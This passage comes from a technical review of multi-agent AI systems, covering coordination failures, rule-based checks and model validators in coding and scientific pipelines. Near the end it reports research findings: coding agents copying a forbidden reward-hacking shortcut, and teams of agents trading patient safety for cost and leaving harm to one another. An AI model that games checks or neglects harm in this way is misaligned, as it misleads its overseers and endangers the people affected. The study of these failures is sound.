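| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| In parallel, told that another agent exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, with messages through a shared file | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| In parallel, with inboxes and agreed checkpoints | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
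| In parallel, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

Six combinations of other models and harnesses showed the same pattern. On contradictory tasks, they averaged 60% with one agent, 19% with agents working in parallel, and 60% with agents taking turns.

In one contradictory task, two agents edited a function that checks whether a name is valid. One rewrote the function's body to apply stricter rules, and the other added an option for names containing dots. Each version passed its own tests, but no automatic merge passed both sets. When the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, it produced a version that passed both.

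Giving each agent better tests for its own part doesn't solve this. When each agent could run the official tests for its own request, agents working in parallel still succeeded on only 38% of contradictory tasks, up from a lower rate without those tests, while one agent with all the tests succeeded on 98%. Messages often came too late. About a third were never read, and only 21% to 23% were read before the recipient's first edit.

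When agents take turns, the second can overwrite the first one's work. On contradictory tasks, 23% of handoffs removed at least half of the lines that the previous agent had just added. Access to the edit history doubled the share of such handoffs across both types of task, from 15% to 30%, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected it to discourage them. The agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task. A handoff should therefore record which request a change serves, as well as who made it.

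### What separate copies cure

Separate copies prevent some failures and postpone others:

| Failure | Effect of separate copies | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's save erases another's | Prevented until the merge | A careless merge can still discard one side |
| Another agent's half-finished code breaks a test | Prevented | Nothing further is needed |
| Two agents change the same lines | Moved to the merge | Git reports a conflict |
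| One agent changes an interface that another uses | Moved to the merge or later | Tests on the combined code |
| Two agents build the same component | Not prevented | Often only a review of the whole project |

Giving each agent a separate copy of the repository can make outdated reads more likely, because the copy doesn't update until the agent fetches the others' changes. In a shared workspace, reopening a file shows the latest version. In the tests by Mediratta and colleagues, 53% of failures on complementary tasks came from changes that merged cleanly but were inconsistent in a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data.

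STORM's developers compared the approaches on Commit0-Lite, in which agents fill in missing code in 16 Python libraries. The figures are the share of each library's tests that passed, averaged across the libraries.

| Model | One agent | Team with separate copies | Team with shared files and version checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
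| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

Version checks beat separate copies with every model, but they beat a single agent only with Sonnet. On the libraries whose files depended most on one another, Sonnet's score fell to 36.3% with separate copies, while it scored 70.9% with version checks. Telling agents in a shared workspace to stay within their own files gave 65.4% over all the libraries, about the same as separate copies.

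Separate copies did better when tested by the researchers who designed that version of the method. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) had a manager map the dependencies before assigning work, and required agents to test their changes before merging. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score on the same benchmark rose from 53.1% for one agent to 59.1% for the team. The team cost about four times as much as the single agent and took more than twice as long.

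How often such conflicts arise in ordinary work is uncertain. *CooperBench* and the tests by Mediratta and colleagues use tasks chosen to need coordination. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed pairs of changes that agents had proposed at the same time, but its sample wasn't representative. Git reported conflicts in 119 of 601 pairs from the same kind of agent and 48 of 115 pairs from different kinds.

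Conflicts that Git doesn't report are harder to count. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework. In only one of 834 runs did a test fail on the combined code after passing with each change alone. That figure probably understates how often such failures happen while agents are still working, because the real changes had already passed human review and the researchers had excluded pairs that Git couldn't merge. When they deliberately changed a function that the other agent was using, the combined code failed in this way in 105 of 108 runs. An accurate message about the change prevented the failure in 82% of runs.

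## LatticeMind: checking files by fixed rules before the next stage runs

Some broken handoffs can be detected from the files alone, before the next stage starts. For example, a path may not exist, or an input file may not refer to the earlier result it needs. *LatticeMind* (Vegh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that prepares physics calculations, with files that must satisfy fixed rules before any calculation runs. In a controlled test, the system passed all 69 runs with the rules and a repair step, compared with 40 without them.

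### A calculation that needs an earlier one

LatticeMind's agents set up calculations in density functional theory, which predicts a material's properties from its electron density (how its electrons are spread among the atoms). A program called a solver starts with a guess at the density, calculates how the electrons would be distributed given that guess, and repeats this until the density stops changing, then saves the result to disk.

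Later calculations read that saved electron density. One of them finds the density of states, which is the number of states that electrons can occupy at each energy and helps show whether a material conducts electricity. This calculation may stop with an error if it can't find the saved electron density, but if it reads one left over from another material, it may run to the end and return a wrong result.

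Such projects often fail even without language models. Vegh and colleagues cite a campaign to build a crystal database in which 67.4% of workflows finished on the first attempt and 14.5% failed despite automatic error handling. The calculations can occupy a supercomputer for a long time, so discovering a bad path late can waste a lot of computing time.

### From a request to a checked project

The user describes a calculation in plain language. One agent looks up the solver's documentation and any files the user has supplied. The orchestrator, called the supervisor, then writes the workflow contract, which lists the stages, the files each stage must read and write, the dependencies between stages, the command that runs each stage, and the checks that must pass first. Other agents choose the numerical settings, build the atomic structure and write the solver's input files.

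Rule-based validators then check the whole project. Every setting must have a name the solver accepts and a value of the right type, and no required setting can be missing. The validators also check the paths to the data files for each chemical element, the contract's declared links between stages, and simple facts about the geometry. These checks don't use language models, although models do review atomic structures that are complex or that an agent has made up.

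When a check fails, the validator sends the specific error to the agent that wrote the file. That agent repairs the file and the validator checks it again. In the tests, LatticeMind allowed at most three repairs and then stopped the project. The solver starts only after the files pass, and users can also require their own approval before each calculation.

In one example, a user asks for the density of states of iron. Because iron is magnetic, the user asks for the solver to treat spin-up and spin-down electrons separately. The user also gives the order of the calculations and requires the second to reuse the electron density that the first saved.

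The supervisor turns this into a contract with two stages and a link between them. The agents write one input file for each stage. The input file for the density of states has a field, `rho.in`, that holds the path to the saved electron density. The validator confirms that `rho.in` points to output from the first stage and that neither file contains unsupported settings. The solver calculates the electron density, then reads it back to calculate the density of states for each spin direction.

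Before anything runs, the rules can compare the path in `rho.in` with where the first calculation will save the density. The saved density doesn't exist until that calculation finishes, so the contract allows the second calculation to start only once the path exists. ClimateAgent's last agent had no such check on the path its program would use, and the agent looked for the cyclone's pressure file in the wrong folder.

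The request made this task easier by mentioning the saved density. But LatticeMind passed both of the benchmark's iron cases, including one that leaves the magnetic settings and the file layout to the agents.

### The benchmark

Vegh and colleagues wrote 44 cases for a solver called RESCU. Nineteen require a material's energy, 12 require a density of states, and the rest cover other properties, such as magnetism and atomic vibrations. A run passed only if it contained the required stages and links and its physical result was close enough to a reference value. LatticeMind ran each case once with each of three models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

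All 132 runs passed, 119 with the first validated plan and 13 after one repair. GPT-5.4-mini needed 3 repairs, and the other two models needed 5 each. All the repairs were in five difficult cases, including magnetic nickel oxide and the vibrations of silicon. Each model had only 44 runs, so the 95% interval for its true pass rate extends down to 92%.

LatticeMind's software also cleans the input files, for example by replacing an alternative name for a setting with the one RESCU accepts. Cleaning raised the share of inputs that followed the solver's format from 37.9% to 84.1%, so the software did much of the correction without sending anything back to an agent. The 119 runs therefore don't show that the models usually wrote valid files unaided.

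### Removing one part at a time

Vegh and colleagues tested eight versions of the system on 23 of the harder cases to find out which parts mattered. They used only GPT-5.4-mini and ran each version three times on every case, for 69 runs per version and 552 in total.

| Version | Runs passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69 | 100% |
| Without the contract | 60 | 87.0% |
| Without the solver's documentation | 58 | 84.1% |
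| With checks but no repair | 55 | 79.7% |
| Repair only after a failed run | 49 | 71.0% |
| Without checks, and therefore without repair | 40 | 58.0% |
| Model alone, with documentation | 1 | 1.4% |
| Model alone | 0 | 0% |

When components are added one at a time to the model alone, the contract appears to matter most because it produces the largest gain, 56.5 percentage points. Documentation raises the pass rate from 0% to 1.4%, the contract raises it to 58.0%, the checks to 79.7%, and repair to 100%.

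Removing one part at a time from the full system suggests that the checks matter more than the contract. Performance drops 42 points without the checks, compared with 13 without the contract.

Both rankings can be right because the parts overlap. Suppose 30 of 100 projects would leave out the link to the saved density. A contract could prevent all 30 errors by making the agents list the link before they write any files. A rule that every density-of-states input must have a `rho.in` path could catch the same 30 errors, and the agents could then repair them. Adding the contract to a system without the rule would therefore gain 30 projects, while removing it from a system with both would lose none, because the agents would still fix the errors the rule catches.

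The checks look more important in the second ranking because repair acts only on errors that the checks find. Removing the checks removes repair too, so the 42 points are the combined value of the two. Documentation has the opposite pattern to the contract. It adds almost nothing to a model working alone, because knowing the right settings doesn't help much if the stages aren't linked, but the full system loses 15.9 points without it.

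The 58.0% in both rankings must come from the same 69 runs, because the study has only eight versions, and a system with only documentation and a contract is the same as the full system without checks and repair. Vegh and colleagues describe the two rankings as consistent, but the matching figure is not independent evidence of that.

The 56.5 points credited to the contract probably overstate its effect. They come from comparing a model writing everything by itself with a team of agents building the project in stages under a contract, so they include whatever the team contributes. The version that repairs only after a failed run offers a rough comparison, since Vegh and colleagues describe it as having no specification before execution. It succeeded in 49 runs, 5 of them because of late repair, so 44 succeeded without a contract, checks or repair. The version with a contract but no checks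 succeeded in 40. The gap could be chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the contract alone adding successes in more than half of all runs.

The rise from 58.0% to 79.7% is also odd, because Vegh and colleagues say that at this point the checks only reject bad projects. Rejecting a bad project doesn't make it correct, which is why the first section's validator formula needed a retry to produce any gain. Cleaning may explain the 15 extra successes. If the validator converts a wrong setting name into the right one, it repairs the file without calling an agent.

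### Checking before or after the run

The alternative to early checking is to run the solver and repair the files if it fails. In the ablation, this approach attempted a repair on 14 failed runs and succeeded on 5. It used about 102,000 tokens per successful run, compared with 49,000 for the full system.

That baseline may be weaker than the best systems of its type. Vegh and colleagues cite GENIUS, an agent for a different solver, which produced a working calculation at the first attempt in 14.2% of cases and recovered 76.3% of the rest after they failed, for a total of about 80%. This suggests that late repair can succeed far more often than 5 times in 14, although the two results can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks and standards of success were different.

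Late repair also depends on a visible failure. Of the 69 runs with late repair, 53 completed and 49 passed, so 4 completed but failed the test. The version without checks also had 4 such runs, along with 25 that never completed. Most failures in this experiment were therefore easy to notice. Early checks mainly prevented incomplete projects, and preventing silent failures was a small part of their benefit.

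The strongest argument for early checks is that they save computing time, but the ablation measures tokens, not solver time. The calculations needed little enough computing that the system could run them without asking for approval. On a calculation that takes a week, catching a bad path beforehand would help much more than the difference in tokens suggests.

Some problems can't be found before the solver runs. A solver works on a grid of points, and a user often can't tell whether the grid is fine enough without repeating the calculation on a finer one. LatticeMind leaves such tests to the solver and relies on an expert to judge whether the physical model suits the question.

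### How independent was the test?

Vegh and colleagues wrote both the rules and the benchmark, drawing on the same material. The rules come from the solver's documentation, its tutorial inputs and tested conventions. The benchmark cases are modified versions of RESCU tutorials, documentation examples and common workflows. No case copies a published example, but the people who wrote the rules knew what kinds of calculation the benchmark would contain.

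The scoring also favours a system that links its stages. A project that recalculates the electron density instead of reusing the saved one wastes time but may still reach the right answer, yet it fails if the case requires reuse. This standard is sensible for long calculations, but it means the low scores of the model alone may partly reflect a failure to reuse files rather than wrong physics.

Four of the six authors work for Nanoacademic Technologies, a software company. In its manual, the company presents LatticeMind as a product with RESCU as its main solver and includes its own licence for LatticeMind. This commercial interest is a reason to want an independent test, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The benchmark data are public, which should make such a test easier.

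The paper gives evidence that an agent could not pass simply by satisfying its own contract. The scorer is a separate program that calls no language model, and LatticeMind had no access to its criteria. The scorer's physical reference values come from the Materials Project, a public database, or from published research. Vegh and colleagues fixed the prompts, starting files and criteria for each case before the runs. They scored all the runs again a month later, using the same reference values and tolerances for every model.

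LatticeMind was also adapted to VASP, a widely used solver, by changing its rules, documentation and helper programs. With GPT-5.4-mini, it passed all 19 VASP cases. Without LatticeMind, the same model wrote inputs that ran in 7 of the 19, although its training data probably included many more VASP files than RESCU files. In 13 cases a later stage had to reuse a saved density, and the model on its own never set up that reuse. This is good evidence that the design isn't specific to RESCU, but the 19 cases belong to the same families as the original 44.

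The third piece of evidence comes from a research project on a material that uses sunlight to split water. LatticeMind had to recreate the setup files for a study of how a cluster of six rhodium atoms changes the surface beneath it. It produced all 23 files across 12 cases, and they passed checks on their structure and links. An expert had designed the study, and the test did not repeat the calculations. The checks also resemble the ones LatticeMind runs on its own files before releasing them. The result therefore shows that the agents can assemble familiar stages in a new order, but it is weaker evidence that the finished study would be correct.

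These results don't show how much a stronger model would gain from the same rules, because the ablation used only GPT-5.4-mini, although the main benchmark includes three models. A model that rarely forgets a link would leave fewer errors for the contract and the checks to fix.

### Checking plans before writing code

A coding agent can write a plan that makes sense on its own but refers to files or functions that don't exist. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tries to catch this before any coding begins. Its developer agent writes a specification, a plan and a task list, each in its own file, and then the code. Before each stage, a read-only search collects relevant facts about the repository. After each stage, a validator checks the new file, for instance by looking for the paths and libraries that the plan mentions. The validator works from a prompt and can run the project's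 tests, so it isn't purely rule-based.

The LatticeMind experiment covered 32 programming tasks in four configurations, for 128 runs in all. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results from 1 to 5. The average was 3.51 with the three planning files but no searches or checks, 3.53 with searches added, 3.57 with checks added, and 3.66 with both. Adding only the checks isolates their effect, which was a tiny 0.06 points.

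Human reviewers didn't confirm even the combined gain in the model's grades. They compared six pairs of finished code changes without knowing which version had produced each one. Of 60 votes, 33 were ties, 19 favoured the version without searches and checks, and 8 favoured the version with them. Six tasks are too few to show that the searches and checks did harm, but they also lengthened the average run from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes.

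On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, searches and checks raised the success rate from 56.5% to 58.2%, or about five more problems solved. Those runs went straight to the code without planning files, so the gain can't come from checking a plan.

The results may differ from LatticeMind's partly because the checks can establish different things. A rule can predict with certainty that a solver will reject an input with an unsupported setting, but a plan that mentions only real files can still describe a poor design. The tasks also left less room for improvement, since the repositories' existing tests passed at least 99.7% of the time in every configuration.

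### Turning written procedures into checked steps

Many organisations keep written procedures that an agent could follow, such as rules for referring a patient to a care programme. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a compiler that uses a language model to turn such a procedure into a program. Each step declares the intermediate results it reads and writes. An ordinary program runs the steps in order, gives each agent only the declared inputs, and checks the output before continuing. If a retry replaces a result, the earlier version stays on disk.

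In the paper's example, a patient qualifies for complex care if the risk score is high or the patient has recently needed urgent treatment. An agent with the whole record in its context may give too much weight to the doctor's request for a different programme, or read "or" as "and". In the compiled version, the agent that decides on complex care receives only the risk score and the treatment history.

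Across 488 tasks in 11 fields, compiled procedures raised the average success rate by 28 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also ran each of 25 medical cases ten times with the same model. With the compiled procedure, all ten runs were correct in about 72% of cases, compared with 16% with the original text.

A single compiled run was right about 88% of the time. If its failures were spread at random, only about 28% of the cases (0.88^10) would succeed ten times in a row. The failures must instead have been concentrated in a few cases, which makes them easier to find because a case that works once will probably work again.

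Results also varied less between models with the compiled procedure. All six models succeeded or all six failed in 80% of the medical cases, compared with 48% with the original text. But the more consistent results were not always more accurate. On warehouse inspections, the compiled procedure scored 50% with each of the three models tested, while one of them, Qwen3-235B, scored 80% with the original text.

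The ablation removes checks made before the procedure runs, when language models compare the compiled procedure with the original, so it doesn't isolate the checks made during the run. The full compiler scored 88% on the medical cases. It scored 80% without simulated trial cases and 72% without any comparison with the original. It scored 48% when it kept the comparison but no longer split up difficult steps, and 0% when it had none of these parts. The original text also scored 48% with the same model, so a careless conversion can be worse than leaving a procedure as it is. The drop from 88% to 80% is only two of the 25 cases.

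### Keeping failures separate from zeros

*PhenoIntel* (Narendren and Kar, 2026) places fixed checks between the stages of a system that measures plants in photographs. Nine agents work in sequence and share one record with a fixed format. Eight checkpoints test, among other things, whether every image file exists, whether the chosen model suits the type of image, and whether each measurement has a unit and a range of uncertainty. Each check takes less than 50 milliseconds and uses no language model.

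One rule in PhenoIntel forbids recording a measurement that never ran as zero. PhenoIntel stores a status with each value, and the next stage receives a missing value instead. Suppose a program counts 40, 42 and 38 ears of wheat in three photographs and fails on a fourth. If it records the failure as zero, the average falls from 40 to 30, and nothing in the table looks wrong.

After a failed check, the system can retry with a lower confidence threshold, switch to a general-purpose model, make one new plan, or report a partial result with an explanation. Lowering the threshold is the riskiest option because it may produce a count by accepting doubtful detections.

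Narendren and Kar report that all 16 of their sessions finished and that the software passed its 1,200 automated tests. They didn't run the system with the checkpoints turned off, so these figures can't show how much the checkpoints helped.

The four systems provide very different evidence about checking intermediate results:

| System | What does the checking | Does a comparison isolate it? |
|---|---|---|
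| LatticeMind | Fixed rules | Mostly: 58.0% without checks or repair, 79.7% with checks, 100% with both |
| Spec Kit Agents | A prompted validator and the project's tests | Yes: a grade of 3.51 without checks, 3.57 with them |
| Compiled procedures | Fixed rules and language models | No, only for the checks made before the procedure is used |
| PhenoIntel | Fixed rules | No |

### What the rules leave out

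PhenoIntel also shows that a result can pass every check and still be unreliable. It trained a model to identify crops in satellite data and recorded a score of 0.973, where 1 is perfect. When Narendren and Kar later tested the same model on all the available data, it scored 0.3728 and almost never recognised two of the four crops. They suspect that the original test set overlapped with the training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the full data would also contain the training examples and should have given a high score too. The checkpoints confirmed that the files and fields were in order, but none repeated the measurement.

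A rule catches only the errors its author anticipated. In the weather example, a year of hourly readings should have 8,760 rows, so counting the rows would reveal that July is missing. A rule that rejects temperatures above 50 °C would catch a July file in Fahrenheit, where an ordinary day reads 75, but would accept a January file in Fahrenheit, where a cold day reads 39.

Rules can also reject good work, as the strict rule about saved results did in *Beyond Approved Actions*. LatticeMind accepts only the settings on its list, so it would presumably reject a valid new setting until someone added it. Vegh and colleagues don't report whether any of the 13 repairs followed a false alarm.

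Unlike many teams of agents, LatticeMind can also establish in advance what the next stage will read. Its saved density goes to a solver, which reads whatever file its input specifies, so a rule can check that input before the solver runs. If the next stage is an agent, it may answer from a different file, as the GPT models did in the PHREEQC experiment. Even if a rule required the agent to open the official report, the agent could still copy the number from another file.

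The contract is the hardest part to check by rule, because a language model writes it. If the supervisor misunderstands the request and leaves out a stage, the agents can build exactly what the contract requires, and the project may pass every check. The external scorer would have caught this in the benchmark, but an ordinary user doesn't have one. A person or another language model has to compare the contract with the request, because the request is in plain language.

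## Language models as validators: the MAST audit and later tests

Many systems use a language model as a validator to try to judge whether a report answers the user's question or whether a plan suits the task, which fixed rules can't do. The 2025 MAST audit of seven multi-agent systems found that such checks were often missing or shallow. Later tests show gains in some systems and losses in others, but few separate the validator's effect from that of other changes.

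### How the audit sorted failures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 runs of seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which both simulate software companies. Depending on the system and benchmark, 41% to 86.7% of tasks failed. The study produced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

Six experts began by reading 150 runs from five of the systems, without a prepared list of failure types. They described each failure in their own words, compared the descriptions across systems, and kept reading until further runs revealed nothing new. This took each expert more than 20 hours.

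Three annotators then tested the definitions. In each of three rounds they labelled five runs separately, discussed their disagreements, and added, merged or rewrote types. They ended with 14 types and an agreement of 0.88, measured by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels that match and p_e is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but these annotators had just settled the definitions together, on only 15 runs. On two systems not used to develop the failure types, the kappa between human annotators was 0.79.

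OpenAI's language model o1 labelled the full collection. On runs that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 94% of the time. This rate is inflated because most failure types are absent from most runs, so a labeller can match often by marking nearly everything absent. The kappa of 0.77 implies that chance alone would have given about 74% agreement. o1 found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported.

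| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), leaving an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%), restarting a conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
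| Verification | 23.5% | Wrong verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they are percentages of all failures rather than of runs, since one run can contain several failures. Missing and wrong verification together make up about one in six failures. Many validators checked only that a program compiled or that no "TODO" comments remained, even when their prompts asked for a thorough review. One chess program from ChatDev passed its reviews but broke down in use because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess.

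These figures don't show how many failed runs better validators would have saved, because a run can succeed despite a careless check if there was no error to catch. In ChatDev runs with a known outcome, missing verification appeared in 10% of both successes and failures, and wrong verification in 20% of successes and 25% of failures.

The mix of models also affects the percentages. CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, produced 1,381 of the recorded failures in 200 runs, or 6.9 per run, compared with 2.5 per run for Qwen2.5-Coder on the same two systems. The other models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so none is newer than early 2025. The failure types may still be useful for current systems, but the percentages probably aren't.

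### What later audits add

In 2026, Pitre and colleagues classified failed debates between agents and tested how many runs such a classification needs. Samples of 50 failed debates contained every broad category but, on average, only 81% of the 26 detailed labels. Samples of 500 still missed about 5%. The labels that took longest to appear included misread tool output and poor sharing of information. Both are important in file handoffs, so MAST's 150 runs may have been too few to reveal every relevant type of failure.

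*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that developers can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failure types to expect. They have to run the system and label the logs, which cost Cemri and colleagues about $1.80 per run with o1. In December 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) and researchers at IBM used MAST in this way on ITBench, a benchmark of IT incidents, to find where runs fail as well as how often.

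### Adding a check to an existing system

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. One of them, ChatDev, normally goes through design, coding and testing once. In the changed version, work ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that all reviews were satisfied. Otherwise the program went through another round, up to a fixed limit. With GPT-4o, successes on 32 small programming tasks rose from 8 (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). Clearer role instructions alone had raised the number to 11.

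The main text attributes the gain to checking the program against the user's overall objective, while the appendix describes the sign-off loop. A loop gives the agents more attempts as well as another check, so we can't attribute all five extra successes to the check. With only 32 tasks, chance could also explain much of the difference. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the same change raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

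The other system, built with the framework AG2, solved 200 school mathematics problems, six times in each version.

| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Original agents, with verification steps in the prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

A separate verifier did no better than a prompt telling the existing agents to check their work. With GPT-4, the verifier produced no statistically significant gain (p = 0.4).

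Cemri and colleagues consider these repairs insufficient, since ChatDev still failed 19 of its 32 tasks. They recommend checking at several levels by testing during the work, consulting outside sources of knowledge, and comparing the result with the user's objective. They also expect that better models alone won't remove these failures, because many arise from how the agents are organised.

### Does a validator help by itself?

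*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes ADP-MA, a system that turns plain-language requests into data-processing programs. In one of its checks, a single model call judges whether the final output is plausible, and the system plans the work again if it isn't. Khurana tried this on eight selected hard tasks, five with wrong answers and three with right ones. The check recovered three of the five wrong answers, kept all three right ones, and took 3.2 seconds.

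That is encouraging, but eight tasks are too few to establish much. A validator that spoiled half of all correct answers would still leave all three correct answers intact one time in eight. A second attempt without a validator might also have corrected some of the wrong answers. When Khurana ran 100 database tasks three times with DeepSeek-3.2, 22 passed in some runs and failed in others.

In a larger test of another check in ADP-MA, by contrast, the system did worse with the check than without it. Before any code exists, a model critic reviews the plan and can require changes. On the 100 database tasks, the system passed 61% with the critic and 68% without it. With code repair switched off, it passed 59% with the critic and 64% without it. Three repeats of the full system ranged from 60% to 64%, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

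The critic flagged unlikely cases, such as a search that finds no rows, and the agents rewrote sound plans to guard against them. These warnings are the false alarms in the first section's formula, and the corrections they led to also did damage. Khurana suggests using the critic only on complex tasks, where plans are more often wrong.

*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a team of agents to repair security flaws in software. Three agents separately trace how an attacker's input reaches the flaw, reproduce the attack, and list the legitimate behaviour that a repair must preserve. A reviewer reruns part of this evidence and sends agents back if anything is missing or contradictory. Another agent then writes the patch, and a second reviewer examines it without access to that agent's reasoning. Shi and colleagues replaced these stages with single agents on 230 tasks with GLM-5.2.

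| Version | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|
| Full system | 168 (73.0%) |
| One agent for the diagnosis | 159 (69.1%) |
| One agent for the patch | 156 (67.8%) |
| One agent for everything | 140 (60.9%) |

Each replacement removes the specialists and their separate contexts along with the reviewer, so the test doesn't isolate the reviewers' effect. Shi and colleagues argue that the two stages reinforce each other, because replacing both loses 28 repairs, more than the sum of the 9 and 12 lost by replacing each one alone.

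That argument is shaky. The version with one agent for everything has the same scores as OpenCode, a coding agent that the paper uses as a baseline, in all three programming languages. It therefore seems to be a different system rather than EviRepair with both stages simplified. Codex, the other baseline, repaired 67.4% with the same model, about as many as the versions with one stage replaced.

On these tasks, the advantage over the better baseline was 8.3 points with Qwen3.8-27B, 5.7 with GLM-5.2 and 1.3 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model with which the baselines did best. On a second benchmark, the advantages were 6.3, 16.7 and 6.3 points. Only the first set of results follows the pattern we would expect if stronger producers leave fewer errors to catch.

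In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) tested a team of agents that answers questions from public data by clarifying the question, finding a dataset, analysing it and writing a report. Using 50 questions and each of five models, they removed one agent at a time and left its work to the orchestrator. A language model then compared the resulting reports with the full team's, and the full team usually won. Each agent and the orchestrator checked results along the way, so no agent had validation as its only job. The ablation therefore measures the value of dividing the work and doesn't isolate the value of a validator.

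The evaluation by Montazeri and colleagues also shows how much the results depend on the judge's instructions. Under one criterion, the judge chooses the report that better covers clarification, data sources, analysis and conclusions, which is close to choosing the report that had an agent for each. On factual consistency, the full team with GPT-4o mini won only 42% of comparisons against the version without an analysis agent, with ties counted as half a win. The judge therefore favored the reports produced without that agent more often, although Montazeri and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that GPT-4o mini depends heavily on it.

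### Why model validators miss errors

A validator may share the producer's misunderstanding. In Dastidar's spreadsheet test, a separately trained validator rescued a few more tasks than the producing model did by checking its own work. This is the expected result, though the numbers are small. Starting the validator in a fresh context, as Cognition does with its code reviewer, keeps out the producer's reasoning but doesn't change what the model learned in training.

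A validator may also judge a description of the result instead of the result itself. Gurram's model judges missed most of the effect of a planted error because their reference texts didn't contain the correct values. PublicAgent's judge had a similar limitation. It checked whether a report's claims fit the evidence in that report, and an agent that analysed the wrong column could still write a consistent report.

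EviRepair handles this problem differently in its two stages. The diagnosis reviewer reruns the attack itself, but the patch reviewer works from the code changes and a table of test results that the patch's author filled in. A validator is more likely to accept a claim without checking it when the work is handed off by file reference, because it sees only a path and a confident summary unless it opens the file.

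Models may also favour work that resembles their own. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents examples of a forbidden shortcut. The agents copied the shortcut in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. Copying a shortcut is different from approving it, and the agents' versions may have been better code. A preference for similar work could also explain part of Dastidar's result, which doesn't distinguish that preference from shared misunderstandings.

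Shared errors weaken the formula from the first section considerably. In its example of ten stages, each 95% reliable, a validator that caught 80% of errors raised the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.89. Suppose the 80% came from a test with planted errors. Half of the producer's real errors come from misunderstandings that the validator shares, and it catches only 10% of those. Its real catch rate is then

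0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

and each stage ends up correct with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.971

Ten stages now succeed with probability 0.75, so the validator's benefit has fallen from 29 percentage points to 15. Adding validators with the same blind spots hardly helps:

| Validators | Errors caught | Ten stages succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.60 |
| One, if all errors were equally easy to catch | 80% | 0.89 |
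| Two, if they also missed errors independently | 96% | 0.96 |
| One, with shared blind spots | 45% | 0.75 |
| Two, with the same blind spots | 53% | 0.78 |
| Any number, with the same blind spots | At most 55% | At most 0.79 |

The table assumes that a retry works 95% of the time, but a producer that misread the request may well misread it again. If those retries succeed 20% of the time, one validator gives 0.73 instead of 0.75. A second check therefore helps most when it uses something new, such as the raw data, a rerun of the program or a model with different training.

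### When each agent leaves the check to the others

In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that people are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this in teams of Claude models. A manager divided a programming task among eight coders, who worked on separate modules in one shared workspace. The researchers compared the team with a single agent given the whole task, running each arrangement about 30 times.

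One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to find at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how the agents traded safety against cost.

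With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases found by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share found by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model as a single agent therefore gives little indication of how a team of its copies will behave.

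A trade-off that favours cost isn't necessarily an error, but in the logs teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did discover it. Coders who noticed harm often treated it as outside their assignment, which is a reasonable way to follow instructions but leaves nobody responsible for the combined result.

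Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work did not reliably bring teams back to the single agent's level. They tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything, each with both ordinary instructions and instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

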